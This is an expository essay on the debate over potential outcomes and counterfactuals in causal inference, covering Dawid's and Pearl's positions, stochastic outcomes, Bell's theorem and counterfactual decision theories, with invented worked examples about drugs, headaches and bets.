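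Battey and Edgar also ask whether seeing the pairs would be enough. They imagine that each person has a perfect twin, so that a researcher observes one outcome with treatment and one without. In one of their examples the outcome is the waiting time until some event, and an exposure adds a fixed amount to the rate of events, say two a year. Someone who would otherwise have one event every ten years now has 2.1 a year, so the average wait becomes 21 times shorter. Someone who would otherwise have 20 a year now has 22, so the average wait shrinks by about a tenth. The average difference in log waiting time is therefore large in a sample of people like the first and small in a sample of people like the second, although the exposure adds the same amount to everybody's rate.

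The stable quantity Battey and Edgar look for is, in this case, the two extra events a year, which is a parameter of the model. They accept that the model may be wrong, and call this the most legitimate objection to their view. But the parameter is clearly useful for decisions, because a person who knows their own rate without the exposure can work out their rate with it. If effects do differ systematically between people, Battey and Edgar follow Cox in wanting researchers to find out why, as the blood test does in the medical example.

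### Jeffreys's law

Dawid's complaint about goats comes from a general principle he named Jeffreys's law, after the geophysicist and Bayesian statistician Harold Jeffreys. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, Dawid (2004) argues that we do not need to distinguish between theories that nobody could eventually tell apart by observation.

Dawid developed the idea for forecasts. Suppose one theory gives a coin a probability of heads of 0.5 on every toss, while another gives 0.5 + 0.1/i on toss number i. Dawid counts such a theory as refuted only if an event occurs to which it gave probability zero. These two theories give probability zero to exactly the same events, so no sequence of tosses, however long, could refute only one of them. The choice between them also hardly matters, because by the thousandth toss their probabilities of heads are 0.5 and 0.5001. A 1962 theorem by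 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that forecasts from theories related in this way converge in the long run.

Models that differ only in ρ agree on every observable forecast from the start, unlike the two coin theories. But they disagree about individual effects, and no amount of data will reduce that disagreement. Dawid says that drawing different causal conclusions from such models defies both Jeffreys's law and common sense. In the coin example, the law describes what forecasts will do, and a theorem supports it. Applied to the pairing, it becomes a rule about what researchers should be willing to conclude, and breaking it is not a mathematical mistake.

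Recent work has made the freedom in the pairing very plain. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, considers an invented trial in which people receive random doses X between 0 and 10. The outcome is normal with variance 1, and its average is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and had an outcome of 5. De Lara builds three models, and they give these answers to the question of how Alice would have done on dose 6:

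| How the model pairs Y(4) with Y(6) | Alice's outcome on dose 6 |
|---|---|
| People keep their rank (correlation 1) | 6.9 |
| Ranks reverse (correlation −1) | 12.6 |
| Correlation 0.61 | about 8.0, give or take 0.8 |

All three models predict the same distribution of outcomes for every dose that a doctor might impose, so the results of any randomised trial would fit all three equally well.

De Lara accepts Dawid's point that some counterfactual statements cannot be falsified, and calls a pairing of this kind "nothing more than choice". But De Lara wants to keep such statements because people use them to define harm and to ask whether a decision was fair to a particular individual. De Lara proposes that researchers estimate the outcome distribution for each dose from data, then openly choose a pairing, which they can change without redoing the estimation. This would at least keep researchers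 from assuming ρ = 1 unintentionally through their notation, but it does not explain why anyone should accept a conclusion that depends on the chosen pairing.

In 2004 Dawid allowed a theory to include terms that correspond to nothing observable, provided that researchers use them only as instruments and take seriously only the conclusions about things they can observe. Such terms can simplify the mathematics. He regards probability itself as one of them, following de Finetti's motto that probability does not exist. A researcher may therefore write down Y(1) and Y(0), give them a joint distribution, and derive the average treatment effect, since any other joint distribution with the same P_1 and P_0 would give the same result. To check whether another conclusion is also legitimate, the researcher can try a second value of ρ, the correlation between Y(1) and Y(0). If the answer changes, the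 conclusion is what Dawid calls a "goat", because it depends on a pairing of outcomes that data cannot reveal.

### Pearl's reply

In his 2000 comment, Pearl distinguished two kinds of empiricist. A pragmatic empiricist asks only questions that observation can answer, but uses any theory that helps answer them. A dogmatic empiricist also requires every term in the theory to refer to something observable. Pearl put Dawid among the dogmatists, quoting his requirement that an analysis involve "only terms subject to empirical scrutiny". He argued that a strict dogmatist would have to give up negative numbers, since nobody observes a negative quantity on its own. He added that some of his colleagues could prove De Moivre's theorem, a formula for cos nθ, without imaginary numbers, but that this was no reason to remove complex analysis from textbooks.

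This succeeds as an argument against banning potential outcomes altogether, and Dawid conceded as much in 2004. It gives less support to conclusions that depend on the pairing. The imaginary numbers in a proof of De Moivre's theorem cancel, and everyone who does the algebra correctly ends with the same formula for cos nθ. Similarly, ρ cancels in the average treatment effect, but it does not cancel in the mean ratio, the share of people harmed or Alice's outcome on dose 6.

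Pearl also argued from history, listing the main results of the previous two decades of causal inference, including propensity scores (the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment) and limits on a drug's effect in trials where some patients don't take what they are assigned. He wrote that all of these could have been derived without counterfactuals, but "they simply were not". He compared the Babylonian astronomers, who predicted the sky better than the Greeks, with Eratosthenes, whose measurement of the Earth grew out of Greek speculation about what lay behind appearances. Dawid agreed that work of great value had come out of the potential-outcomes framework, but he credited the sound intuition of researchers who succeeded even though the framework was unsuitable. It is hard to tell from this history which explanation is right, but potential outcomes have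 clearly helped many people find results, including results that Dawid counts as sheep.

Pearl's most ambitious argument was that Dawid's warning about untestable assumptions is either empty or self-contradictory. If a conclusion has no practical consequences, it does no harm that it rests on a doubtful assumption. If it does have practical consequences, they provide a test. The medical example shows a gap in this reasoning. A doctor who believes that the drug harms 21% of patients may refuse to prescribe it, while a doctor who believes that it harms nobody prescribes it to everyone. The belief therefore affects whether 210 or 490 patients in 1,000 recover. But those recoveries show only P_0 and P_1, which both doctors already knew, and not how many patients the drug harms.

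Pearl was right, however, that Dawid's original claim was too sweeping. Dawid had written that nobody can assess empirically "the validity of any modeling assumption" about counterfactual quantities. Pearl answered that data can refute some of these assumptions, such as *monotonicity*, the assumption that treatment harms nobody. Suppose researchers run the trial, in which 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% without it, and also record what happens when similar patients choose for themselves. If consistency holds, so that a chosen treatment has the same result as an imposed one, every patient who recovers would do so under at least one of the treatments. The share of such patients is the 49% who would recover with the drug plus those whom the drug harms. If the drug harms nobody, at most 49% can recover. So if 60% of the patients who choose for themselves recover, monotonicity is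 false and the drug harms at least 11% of the population.

A rate of 40% would have been consistent with monotonicity but would not have proved it. Tests like these can narrow the range of possible pairings, sometimes by a lot, but they rarely identify a single one.

Pearl proposed testing counterfactual claims by treating the same people repeatedly. He compared counterfactuals with physical laws such as Ohm's law, which an engineer can use to work out what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current. Nobody can pass two currents through the resistor at once, but the engineer can change the current and measure again. Pearl reads the claim that aspirin cured someone's headache as a prediction about that person's next headache, which researchers can check by following people through many headaches. The method assumes that people do not change over time, an assumption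 he regards as testable in principle.

Imbens and Rubin would object that the same person on another day is a different unit. In the comments on the blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez SUTVA is mostly not necessary* (2026), one statistician replied that carrying a result from one occasion to another takes assumptions, but so does carrying it from one person to another. The reply is fair, and repeating a treatment can distinguish models that an ordinary trial cannot. Suppose that in one population 49% of patients always recover under a given drug and the rest never do, while in another every patient has a 49% chance of recovery each time they take it. A trial with one dose per patient would find 49% recovery in both. If the patients who recovered take the drug for a second episode, all of them recover in the first population but only 49% do in the second.

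For the second population, though, repetition only confirms that each patient's own P_1 and P_0 give recovery probabilities of 0.49 and 0.21. The probability that the drug made the difference in any single episode could still be anything from 0.28 to 0.49. Repetition is also impossible for many of the most important outcomes, such as death.

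## Whether potential outcomes exist before treatment

Dawid also doubts that Y(1) and Y(0) are paired in one person in some definite way that no trial can reveal. In 2000 he gave the name *fatalism* to the view that potential outcomes are fixed attributes of a person, like a blood group, and that treatment only uncovers one of them. On this view, a patient still choosing between a drug and no drug already has a definite outcome for each.

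Dawid's argument about decisions does not depend on this objection. The derivation showing that the pairing does not affect expected loss assumes, for the sake of argument, that potential outcomes exist. The objection matters for questions about the pairing itself, such as how many patients a drug harms. In the medical example, the trial data are consistent with any number from 0 to 210 in 1,000. If potential outcomes don't exist, no number in that range is the true one.

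### The charge of fatalism

Dawid and Senn return to the objection in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, starting from the fact that an outcome depends partly on what happens after the treatment. Suppose a patient has an operation, catches an infection on the ward four days later and dies. The infection had not happened when the patient agreed to the operation. Someone who says that the patient already had a definite Y(1) at that point must hold that the infection was already certain to occur.

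Y(1) could have a fixed value before treatment only in a deterministic world, where the state of everything at one moment determines all that follows. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described nature this way in 1814 and attributed apparent randomness to our ignorance. If chance plays a part in who catches the infection, the patient could either survive the operation or die after it, so Y(1) has no single value beforehand. Dawid notes in his slides that P_x allows for an outcome that develops by chance after the treatment.

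If the world is deterministic, the pair of potential outcomes exists before treatment, but to work it out a doctor would need to know the position of every bacterium on the ward, among many other things. No doctor knows all this, so the doctor still has to weigh the possible outcomes using P_1 and P_0.

Finally, the objection applies to the choice of treatment, which in a deterministic world is as fixed as the infection. A patient who was always going to refuse the operation was never going to have an outcome under it. To give Y(1) a meaning, we have to imagine a free agent who changes the treatment from outside and leaves everything else as it was. Such an agent is hard to reconcile with determinism.

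This point about free choice is the weakest part of the objection. A randomised trial only requires that the choice of treatment be independent of the other things that affect the patient. The computer that allocates treatments may be deterministic, but its random numbers have no connection with the patient's immune system. The point about ignorance is true, but it concerns what a doctor can use, not whether potential outcomes exist. Whether they exist before treatment therefore depends on the claims about later events and determinism.

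### Pearl's functional model

In his 2000 comment, Pearl admitted that the pair looks "horridly fatalistic" if it belongs to a person, who then seems doomed to react in a set way. His answer was to attach the pair to the person's whole situation instead. Let u stand for everything that could affect the outcome apart from the treatment, including biological, psychological and even spiritual factors, both before and after the treatment. The treatment and u together then fix the outcome:

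y = f(x, u), so that Y(1) = f(1, u) and Y(0) = f(0, u).

Suppose that X and Y each take only the values 0 and 1, with Y = 1 for recovery. For a given u, the function f has to give one value for x = 0 and one for x = 1. With two possibilities for each, there are only four ways to do this:

| Response type | Function | Y(0) | Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recover either way | y = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovers only if treated | y = x | 0 | 1 |
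| Recovers only if untreated | y = 1 − x | 1 | 0 |
| Recovers either way | y = 1 | 1 | 1 |

However many things u includes, each value of u selects one of these four functions, so ordinary circumstances determine the pair Y(1) and Y(0) that Dawid calls metaphysical. Every possible situation therefore belongs to one of four classes, and the probabilities of these classes are the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0).

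Suppose that whether a headache goes away within an hour depends only on aspirin, whether the headache is severe (probability 0.4), and whether a neighbour makes a noise during that hour (probability 0.3, regardless of severity).

| Situation u | Probability | With aspirin | Without aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, quiet | 0.42 | goes | goes |
| Mild, noisy | 0.18 | goes | stays |
| Severe, quiet | 0.28 | goes | stays |
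| Severe, noisy | 0.12 | stays | stays |

The headache goes away with probability 0.88 with aspirin and 0.42 without it. A trial that recorded only treatments and outcomes would show that aspirin helps in at least 46% of cases and at most 58%, the share of headaches that would stay without it. Someone who also knew this table would know that aspirin helps in exactly 46% of cases and never makes a headache last. Pearl is therefore right that potential outcomes need not be mysterious. To the extent that researchers can measure u, they can learn how the two potential outcomes are paired.

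The same example shows how much Pearl conceded. When a person with a mild headache reaches for the tablets at noon, the neighbour may or may not make a noise at half past twelve, so the person does not yet belong to a row of the table. The pair is not an attribute of the person before treatment, unless it is already certain whether the noise will happen.

The neighbour's noise happens whether or not the person takes aspirin, so it makes sense to hold it fixed while supposing a different treatment. But if a patient took a drug and stayed at home, nothing that happened to them shows whether they would have caught an infection on a hospital ward after an operation. For this patient, u determines Y(1) only if it includes whether they would have caught the infection, which is itself a potential outcome. In a deterministic world, that follows from earlier facts, such as where the bacteria were,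 so u can consist of those facts. If chance is involved, no set of actual events determines whether they would have caught it. Pearl's reply avoids treating the person as doomed, but it still needs determinism to guarantee that both potential outcomes exist.

Pearl openly accepted this. He wrote that his functional model mirrors Laplace's conception of nature, as do the structural equations used in economics, biology and engineering. He added that this conception has never failed to match large-scale data, and that only quantum phenomena might conflict with it. This record supports the model less than it seems to, because Dawid shows that for any P_1 and P_0, someone can invent a u and an f that reproduce them, so no trial comparing two treatments could have conflicted with the functional form. He calls such a u "somewhat imaginary" because it usually matches nothing observable.

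*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) presents this as a dilemma for Pearl, who often replaces u with a *response variable* that records which of the four functions applies. If a response variable describes real features of the patient's situation, Pearl has to show that such features always exist. If it is a label added for convenience, any conclusion that depends on it is about the label, not the patient. Beckers quotes a 2011 remark in which Pearl allowed a response variable to be either a person's name or the set of characteristics relevant to that person's response, as if the choice made little difference.

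Pearl also argued that statisticians who don't believe in determinism can treat deterministic models as limits of probabilistic ones, as mathematicians treat irrational numbers as limits of rational ones. He pointed out that some of Dawid's own "sheep" involve such limits. When some patients in a trial don't take what they are assigned, researchers can still calculate bounds on the drug's average effect, and Dawid accepts these as safe. But the probabilities that reach those bounds describe patients with fixed behaviour, such as people who never take the drug whatever they are assigned. This is a good reason to use fixed types in a calculation, but not to think that patients have them. Dawid's 2004 position on instrumental terms already allows the calculation.

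Pearl still has a strong reason to keep f. In 2022 he wrote that the "functional, quasi-deterministic nature" of his models allows researchers to derive every counterfactual from them. If that is the only way to get counterfactuals, people who reject determinism must give them up.

### A chance of recovery for each person

Some defenders of potential outcomes agree with Dawid about determinism but keep the framework by replacing each person's single outcome under each treatment with a probability distribution, called a *stochastic potential outcome*. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, later work by Greenland and James Robins, and a 2012 paper by Tyler VanderWeele and Robins. For a yes-or-no outcome, each person i has a chance of recovery with treatment, p1(i), and a chance without it, p0(i). The individual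 effect is then p1(i) − p0(i).

If the neighbour's noise really is a matter of chance, the aspirin example looks like this:

| Headache | Share of people | Chance it goes with aspirin | Chance it goes without | Effect on the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Severe | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The average effect is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, as before. In general, the mean of p1(i) over a population is the share who would recover if everyone took the treatment, so the average treatment effect is still the difference between two means, and a randomised trial still estimates it.

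A drawback is that the effect on a single occasion no longer has a definite value. If someone with a mild headache took aspirin and the headache went away, we can say only that there was a 70% chance it would have gone away anyway. In the version that Robins and Greenland proposed in reply to Dawid in 2000, the outcome under the treatment a person did not receive has a probability but no defined value. People also no longer fall into the four response types. Harm now means that a drug lowers a person's chance of recovery. If every patient in the medical example has a 49% chance of recovery with the drug and a 21% chance without it, the drug harms nobody in this sense, whereas with fixed pairs of outcomes it could harm up to 21% of patients.

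Stochastic potential outcomes differ from Dawid's hypothetical distributions. The number p1(i) is supposed to be a fact about the patient whether or not anyone knows it, while P_1 expresses what a decision maker can predict from what they know. For a doctor who cannot tell the patients apart, P_1 is the average of the p1(i), so both approaches recommend the same treatment. A trial with one dose per patient shows the averages of p1(i) and p0(i), but still not whether the patients with a high chance under treatment also have a high chance without it. The share of patients whose chance the drug lowers therefore remains unknown, unless researchers can treat the same people repeatedly or find characteristics that predict which patients these are.

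Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, uses a card game to explain how the stochastic version differs from the usual framework. In the usual framework, each person starts with one face-down card for each treatment, marked "cured" or "not cured", and taking a treatment turns its card over. In the stochastic version, each card becomes a shuffled deck, and taking a treatment means drawing a card at random from its deck. If 80% of the cards in that deck are marked "cured", the person has an 80% chance of being cured.

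Anyone who assumes that potential outcomes are fixed before treatment is committed to a logical principle called *Conditional Excluded Middle*, which says that either a person would be cured if they took the treatment, or they would not be cured if they took it. Robert Stalnaker accepted this principle and David Lewis rejected it. Lin reads Dawid's charge of fatalism as an objection to it, since in a world with chance, a person who took the treatment might or might not be cured.

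Lin then considers an argument on the other side. The theory of Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, which won half of the 2021 Nobel prize in economics, relies on the principle, and perhaps we should accept whatever our best theories cannot do without. The theory covers studies in which researchers can offer a treatment at random but cannot make people take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% take it and 45% recover among people who receive the offer, while 30% take it and 31% recover among the rest. The estimated effect is the difference in recovery divided by the difference in uptake:

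(0.45 − 0.31) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.28.

On the standard reading, this is the average effect among *compliers*, the people who would take the treatment if offered it and not otherwise. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) objects that this category treats each person's behaviour under each offer as already fixed. Dawid makes the same objection about outcomes.

Lin proves that the same formula works with decks, where it gives an average of the individual effects weighted by how much the offer raises each person's chance of taking the treatment. Someone whose chance rises from 0.2 to 0.8 counts three times as much as someone whose chance rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The theorem assumes that the offer lowers nobody's chance, much as the original assumes that nobody does the opposite of what researchers encourage. Economists can therefore keep their estimates without assuming that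 anyone's behaviour or outcome is settled in advance, and the theory's success is not evidence that it is.

The choice between a fixed and a stochastic outcome depends on the treatment. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, imagine that some headaches are migraines, which never respond to a certain drug, while others respond with some probability. For migraine patients the potential outcome is fixed, and for the rest it may be random. The distinction is between variation across people and uncertainty within one person. The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman made a similar point at a 2026 conference, saying that real outcomes are random, and the blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* endorses her view.

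Gelman and Mikhaeil also note that a stochastic model becomes deterministic if the random draw is treated as a hidden value that existed all along. The two versions have the same implications for the population and differ only about individuals. This difference doesn't affect a decision if the loss depends only on the outcome that occurs, but it can if the loss also depends on what would have happened under another action, as the example in their title is meant to show.

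### What Bell's theorem rules out

Physicists have tested a claim similar to fatalism, that a measurement reveals a value that already existed. In 1964 John Bell proved that if this claim is true, and nothing done to one particle affects another far away, experimental results must fall within certain limits.

In a simple version of the test, a source sends two particles in opposite directions. A physicist at each end picks one of two measurements, 0 or 1, and gets the result "yes" or "no". The choice of measurement works like a choice of treatment. Suppose that the left particle has potential outcomes A(0) and A(1), that the right particle has B(0) and B(1), and that the measurement at one end does not affect the result at the other.

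A pair of particles succeeds if its two results agree, except when both physicists pick measurement 1, in which case it succeeds if they differ. To succeed with every choice of measurements, a pair would need A(0) = B(0), A(0) = B(1), A(1) = B(0) and A(1) ≠ B(1). But the three equalities imply that A(1) = B(1). So a pair can succeed for at most three of the four combinations of measurements, and if the physicists choose at random, at most 75% of pairs can succeed in the long run. Quantum theory predicts about 85% for suitably prepared particles, and experiments have agreed with quantum theory.

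Robins, VanderWeele and Gill (2012), in *A proof of Bell's inequality in quantum mechanics using causal interactions*, derived Bell's result from the theory of potential outcomes, using methods developed to test whether one person's treatment affects another's outcome. The derivation shows that the experiments do not settle whether particles have potential outcomes. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that the conclusion in Neyman's framework is that two treatments interfere with each other. Someone can therefore keep potential outcomes for particles by accepting that a measurement at one end changes the response at the other, however far apart the particles are. Someone who rejects this can conclude instead that the results of measurements nobody made do not exist.

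This is a reason not to treat determinism as obvious, but it has little bearing on medicine. Bell's test needs pairs of entangled particles, and a medical trial has nothing equivalent. An ordinary trial also can't produce a similar contradiction, because some joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0) always fits its results. Chance at the level of atoms might still affect some patients, since radiation from a decaying atom can damage a cell's DNA. Nobody knows how often such events decide whether a patient recovers.

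### Counterfactuals without determinism

Pearl thinks counterfactuals need an underlying deterministic model, and Dawid has used this as a reason to avoid them. Beckers rejects Pearl and Dawid's shared assumption and, as a compromise, offers a way to assign probabilities to counterfactuals when the outcome depends partly on chance.

Beckers first argues that determinism would not be enough for Pearl even if it were true. Suppose a system has three indivisible basic states, 1, 2 and 3, and an outcome Y always equals the state. A researcher records only whether the state is 1. When it isn't, Y may be 2 or 3, so the researcher's model involves chance although the world does not. Pearl would add a variable W that determines whether Y is 2 or 3. But W needs at least two values, and a standard causal model must allow each value of W to be combined with each value of the recorded variable. State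 1 would then have a separate version for each value of W, although it was supposed to be indivisible.

Beckers argues that nobody has an independent rule for choosing the right variables, and that many useful ones, such as inflation or civil war, have no agreed translation into microscopic facts. This is his answer to the objection that the researcher should have recorded the full state. The example shows that Pearl cannot infer "my model contains a real u" from "the world is deterministic". It does not show that potential outcomes fail to exist, because the basic state always determines Y in the example's world.

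Beckers's own proposal applies to models that are *causally complete*, meaning they include every cause of the outcome and the rest is chance. Suppose this is true of the medical example, so that every patient has a 49% chance of recovery with the drug and a 21% chance without it. One patient takes the drug and recovers. We have learned how the chance process started by the drug turned out, but no process without the drug took place, so we have no reason to revise the 21%. The probability that this patient would not have recovered without the drug is therefore 79%. Under Pearl's approach, we can conclude from the same data only that this probability lies between 57% and 100%.

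Mathematically, this means treating Y(1) and Y(0) as independent once the model includes every cause. Dawid suggested the same assumption in 2000, as did Robins and Greenland in their reply to him. Beckers proves that the proposal agrees with one Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern published in 2024.

The 79% figure depends heavily on the model being complete. In the invented blood test example, carriers of the marker recover at 18% with the drug and 32% without, and non-carriers at 80% and 10%. Among patients who took the drug and recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without it is 68% for carriers and 90% for non-carriers. Most of these patients are non-carriers, so the average is 86%, not 79%. Discovering the marker would show that the earlier model was incomplete, which makes completeness easier to test than a value of the correlation ρ. But researchers can never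 show that they have found every cause. They also can't test whether the two outcomes are independent, and Beckers does not claim that evidence favours independence over other pairings. Beckers argues that any other pairing adds a connection between the outcomes that corresponds to nothing real.

Beckers accepts that the method is useful in practice only where people can establish that a model is complete. They can do this for computer programs and some manufacturing processes because they built them, but they are far from being able to do it for patients.

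The framework that Park, Yang and Icard (2026) present in *Counterfactual spaces* does not assume an answer to this question. They represent what happened and what might have happened as two worlds, with one probability distribution over both, and let the modeller choose how closely the worlds are related, from independent to exactly matching. In Pearl's models, the worlds share all their random influences by definition. For the headache sufferer, a modeller using Park, Yang and Icard's framework could give both worlds the same noise from the neighbour but let a lottery draw come out differently in each.

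Park and colleagues also separate counterfactuals from interventions. Suppose a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if someone had forced them to attend, or if they had attended unprompted. The answers may differ, because a student who attends unprompted may also study more.

Their axioms allow every pairing that the older frameworks allow, and many others. A modeller who wants an answer about one student or one patient therefore still has to say how much the two worlds share and justify that choice.

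## Counterfactual conditionals in theories of rational choice

Dawid presents causal inference as ordinary decision theory with data. But some versions of decision theory use statements about what would happen under actions the decision maker never takes. If every good version needs such statements, Dawid's approach depends on counterfactuals.

### Savage's states and acts

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known account of choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's *states of the world* describe everything relevant that the person does not control, in enough detail to fix the result of every available act. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. To evaluate an act x, the person weights the value of its consequence in each state s by the probability of that state:

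U(x) = Σ_s P(s) V(x, s).

V measures how good a consequence is, so it works like a loss with the sign reversed.

The earlier table about aspirin and the noisy neighbour is a Savage table. Its rows are states, such as a mild headache and a quiet hour, and the acts are taking aspirin and not taking it. Each row gives the result of both acts, so each state fixes both Y(1) and Y(0). Savage's acts therefore have the same form as potential outcomes, with states in place of individuals.

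Savage's axioms also support the earlier conclusion that the pairing makes no difference to the choice. They imply that a person is indifferent between two acts that give every consequence the same probability, whichever states produce it.

Savage's formula works only if the person's act does not affect the probabilities of the states. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, gives the example of a student who can study or go to a party the night before a test. The student would rather party than study, whether they pass or fail, but cares more about passing. If the states are "pass" and "fail", partying is better in both, so the formula favours it even though partying makes failure more likely. To repair the table, the student can use the four response types as states. With invented numbers:

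| State | Probability | Value of studying | Value of partying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 0.4 | 10 | 12 |
| Passes only after studying | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Passes only after partying | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Fails either way | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected value | | 9 | 6 |

These states are pairs of potential outcomes. But the expected values in the last row depend only on the probability of passing, which is 0.9 after studying and 0.4 after partying. If the four states had probabilities 0.36, 0.54, 0.04 and 0.06, the expected values would still be 9 and 6. The student can use the pairs to fill in the table, but doesn't need to know how probable each pair is.

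### Acts as lotteries

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, presents an older theory that has no states. It treats each option as a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. One of its axioms about preferences between lotteries requires that someone who prefers lottery P to lottery Q also prefer a coin toss between P and a third lottery R to a coin toss between Q and R. People who satisfy the axioms choose as if they were maximising expected utility. In this theory, two tickets that each have a 50% chance of winning $100 are equally good, whether they would win on the same result of a coin toss or on opposite results.

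Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used probabilities in this way in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which Dawid cites for his own rule of choice. Each branch of Dawid's decision tree leads to a lottery, P_1 for taking aspirin and P_0 for not taking it.

Savage's states do serve a purpose that lotteries can't. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with probabilities, while Savage derives them from a person's preferences by comparing acts that have the same consequences in some states and different ones in others. Justifying probabilities this way requires the whole table. Dawid doesn't need it, because he assumes in his third premise that a probability distribution can represent the person's uncertainty.

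Heckerman and Shachter make a similar distinction in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*. They use influence diagrams, which show how decisions and uncertain quantities depend on one another. They conclude that an ordinary diagram is adequate for making decisions but not for determining whether a cured patient would have been cured without the doctor's recommendation. To answer that question, they duplicate the decisions and everything that responds to them, so that the diagram represents what happens with and without the recommendation.

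### "If I did this, that would happen"

Some philosophers put counterfactuals into the formula for expected utility itself. Pearl credits Robert Stalnaker with the idea in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. They weight the value of each outcome by the probability of a conditional:

U(x) = Σ_y P(X←x □→ Y = y) V(y).

The symbol □→ stands for "if … were the case, … would be the case". In the aspirin table, "if I took aspirin, the headache would go" is true in every row except the one with a severe headache and a noisy neighbour, so its probability is 0.88.

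If potential outcomes exist, this conditional means that Y(x) = y, and its probability is P_x(y). Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives the same answer as Dawid's. Each term contains only one conditional, so the formula never uses the probability that "if I took aspirin, the headache would go" and "if I did not take it, the headache would stay" are both true. Such joint probabilities depend on how the potential outcomes are paired.

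Gibbard and Harper need an assumption that Dawid doesn't. Gallow (2024), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, calls it *counterfactual determinacy*. Under this assumption, exactly one conditional of the form "if I did this, that outcome would result" is true for each available act. This is slightly stronger than Conditional Excluded Middle, the principle that Lin connects with Dawid's charge of fatalism. Some philosophers accept that a coin nobody tosses would land heads or tails if tossed, but deny that either "it would land heads if tossed" or "it would land tails if tossed" is true. Gibbard and Harper's formula assigns probabilities to these two conditionals, so one of them must be true.

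Gallow shows how the formula can fail. Someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so you lose $99 or $100. Suppose the toss is chancy and there is no fact about how it would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. You give each a probability of zero, so the bet's value is 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0. Refusing the bet is also worth 0, so taking it is permissible according to the formula.

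The same thing would happen in the medical example if recovery were a matter of chance. "This patient would recover if treated" and "this patient would not recover if treated" would both be false, and so would the corresponding conditionals about no treatment. Treating and not treating would each have a value of 0, although 49% of patients recover with the drug and only 21% without it.

David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals gave him a reason to deny determinacy. On this theory, "if A were true, C would be true" holds if C is true in all the possible worlds that make A true and are otherwise most similar to ours. Fusco points out that for a fair coin, a world with heads and a world with tails seem equally similar to ours, so it is neither true that the coin would land heads if tossed nor true that it would land tails. Hájek (2025) includes chancy outcomes among several foundational problems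 for explaining counterfactuals through similarity.

### Chances in place of outcomes

In 1981 Lewis proposed a formula that allows for chance. A *dependency hypothesis* K states how the things a person cares about depend causally on what they do. Lewis builds it from one conditional for each act, such as "if I took the bet, the chance of heads would be 0.5". The value of an act is then

U(x) = Σ_K P(K) V(x, K),

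where V(x, K) is the expected value of act x if K is true. For the coin bet there is only one hypothesis to consider, and the value is 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, so you should refuse.

Suppose a doctor is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. The chance of recovery with the drug would be 69% under the first and 29% under the second. Without the drug, it would be 21% under both. If the doctor thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, the probability of recovery is 49% with the drug and 21% without it, as before.

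We can rewrite Lewis's formula to compare it with Dawid's. Let p_{x,K}(y) be the chance of outcome y under act x if K is true, and let value depend only on the outcome. Then

U(x) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_y p_{x,K}(y) V(y) = Σ_y V(y) [Σ_K P(K) p_{x,K}(y)].

The expression in brackets is a distribution for the outcome of act x, and it has the same role as P_x. Dawid averages over the unknown means μ1 and μ0 in the same way. Each K pairs a chance under treatment with a chance without it, but U(1) uses only the chances under treatment and U(0) only the chances without it.

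Brian Skyrms used the same formula but was wary of what he called "the ambiguity of subjunctive conditionals". His hypotheses describe the causally relevant factors that the person cannot influence. Gallow shows that the two versions agree as long as each hypothesis, together with an act, fixes the chances and the person has no special information about the future. Skyrms comes closest to Dawid because his theory doesn't start from counterfactuals, although it does start from the idea of causal influence.

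Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce allowed even the chances to be indeterminate. Joyce says the facts don't support any particular number for the chance that a child you never had would have grown up to be a dentist. This is less of a problem for Dawid, whose P_x is a person's own uncertainty. Dawid says there is no "objective" P_1 for researchers to uncover. Someone who compares today's headache with their own past headaches may reach a different P_1 from someone who compares it with other people's.

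### Hedden and Gallow

Causal decision theories evaluate an act by what it can influence, and philosophers usually count Gibbard and Harper's theory among them. Hedden (2023) argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* that this classification is mistaken. He holds that people should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would probably occur if they performed it, and he considers this theory different from causal decision theory and better.

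In one of Hedden's examples, you want a window broken and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw too, your rock will knock theirs aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but it would only waste effort, because the window will break whatever you do.

Gallow replies that causal decision theorists do not give the throw credit for the breakage. He distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens, and says that only influence matters to choice. This is close to Dawid's distinction between the two aspirin questions. Whether your throw broke the window is a question about the cause of an effect, while your decision depends on the probability that the window breaks if you throw and if you don't, which is 1 in both cases.

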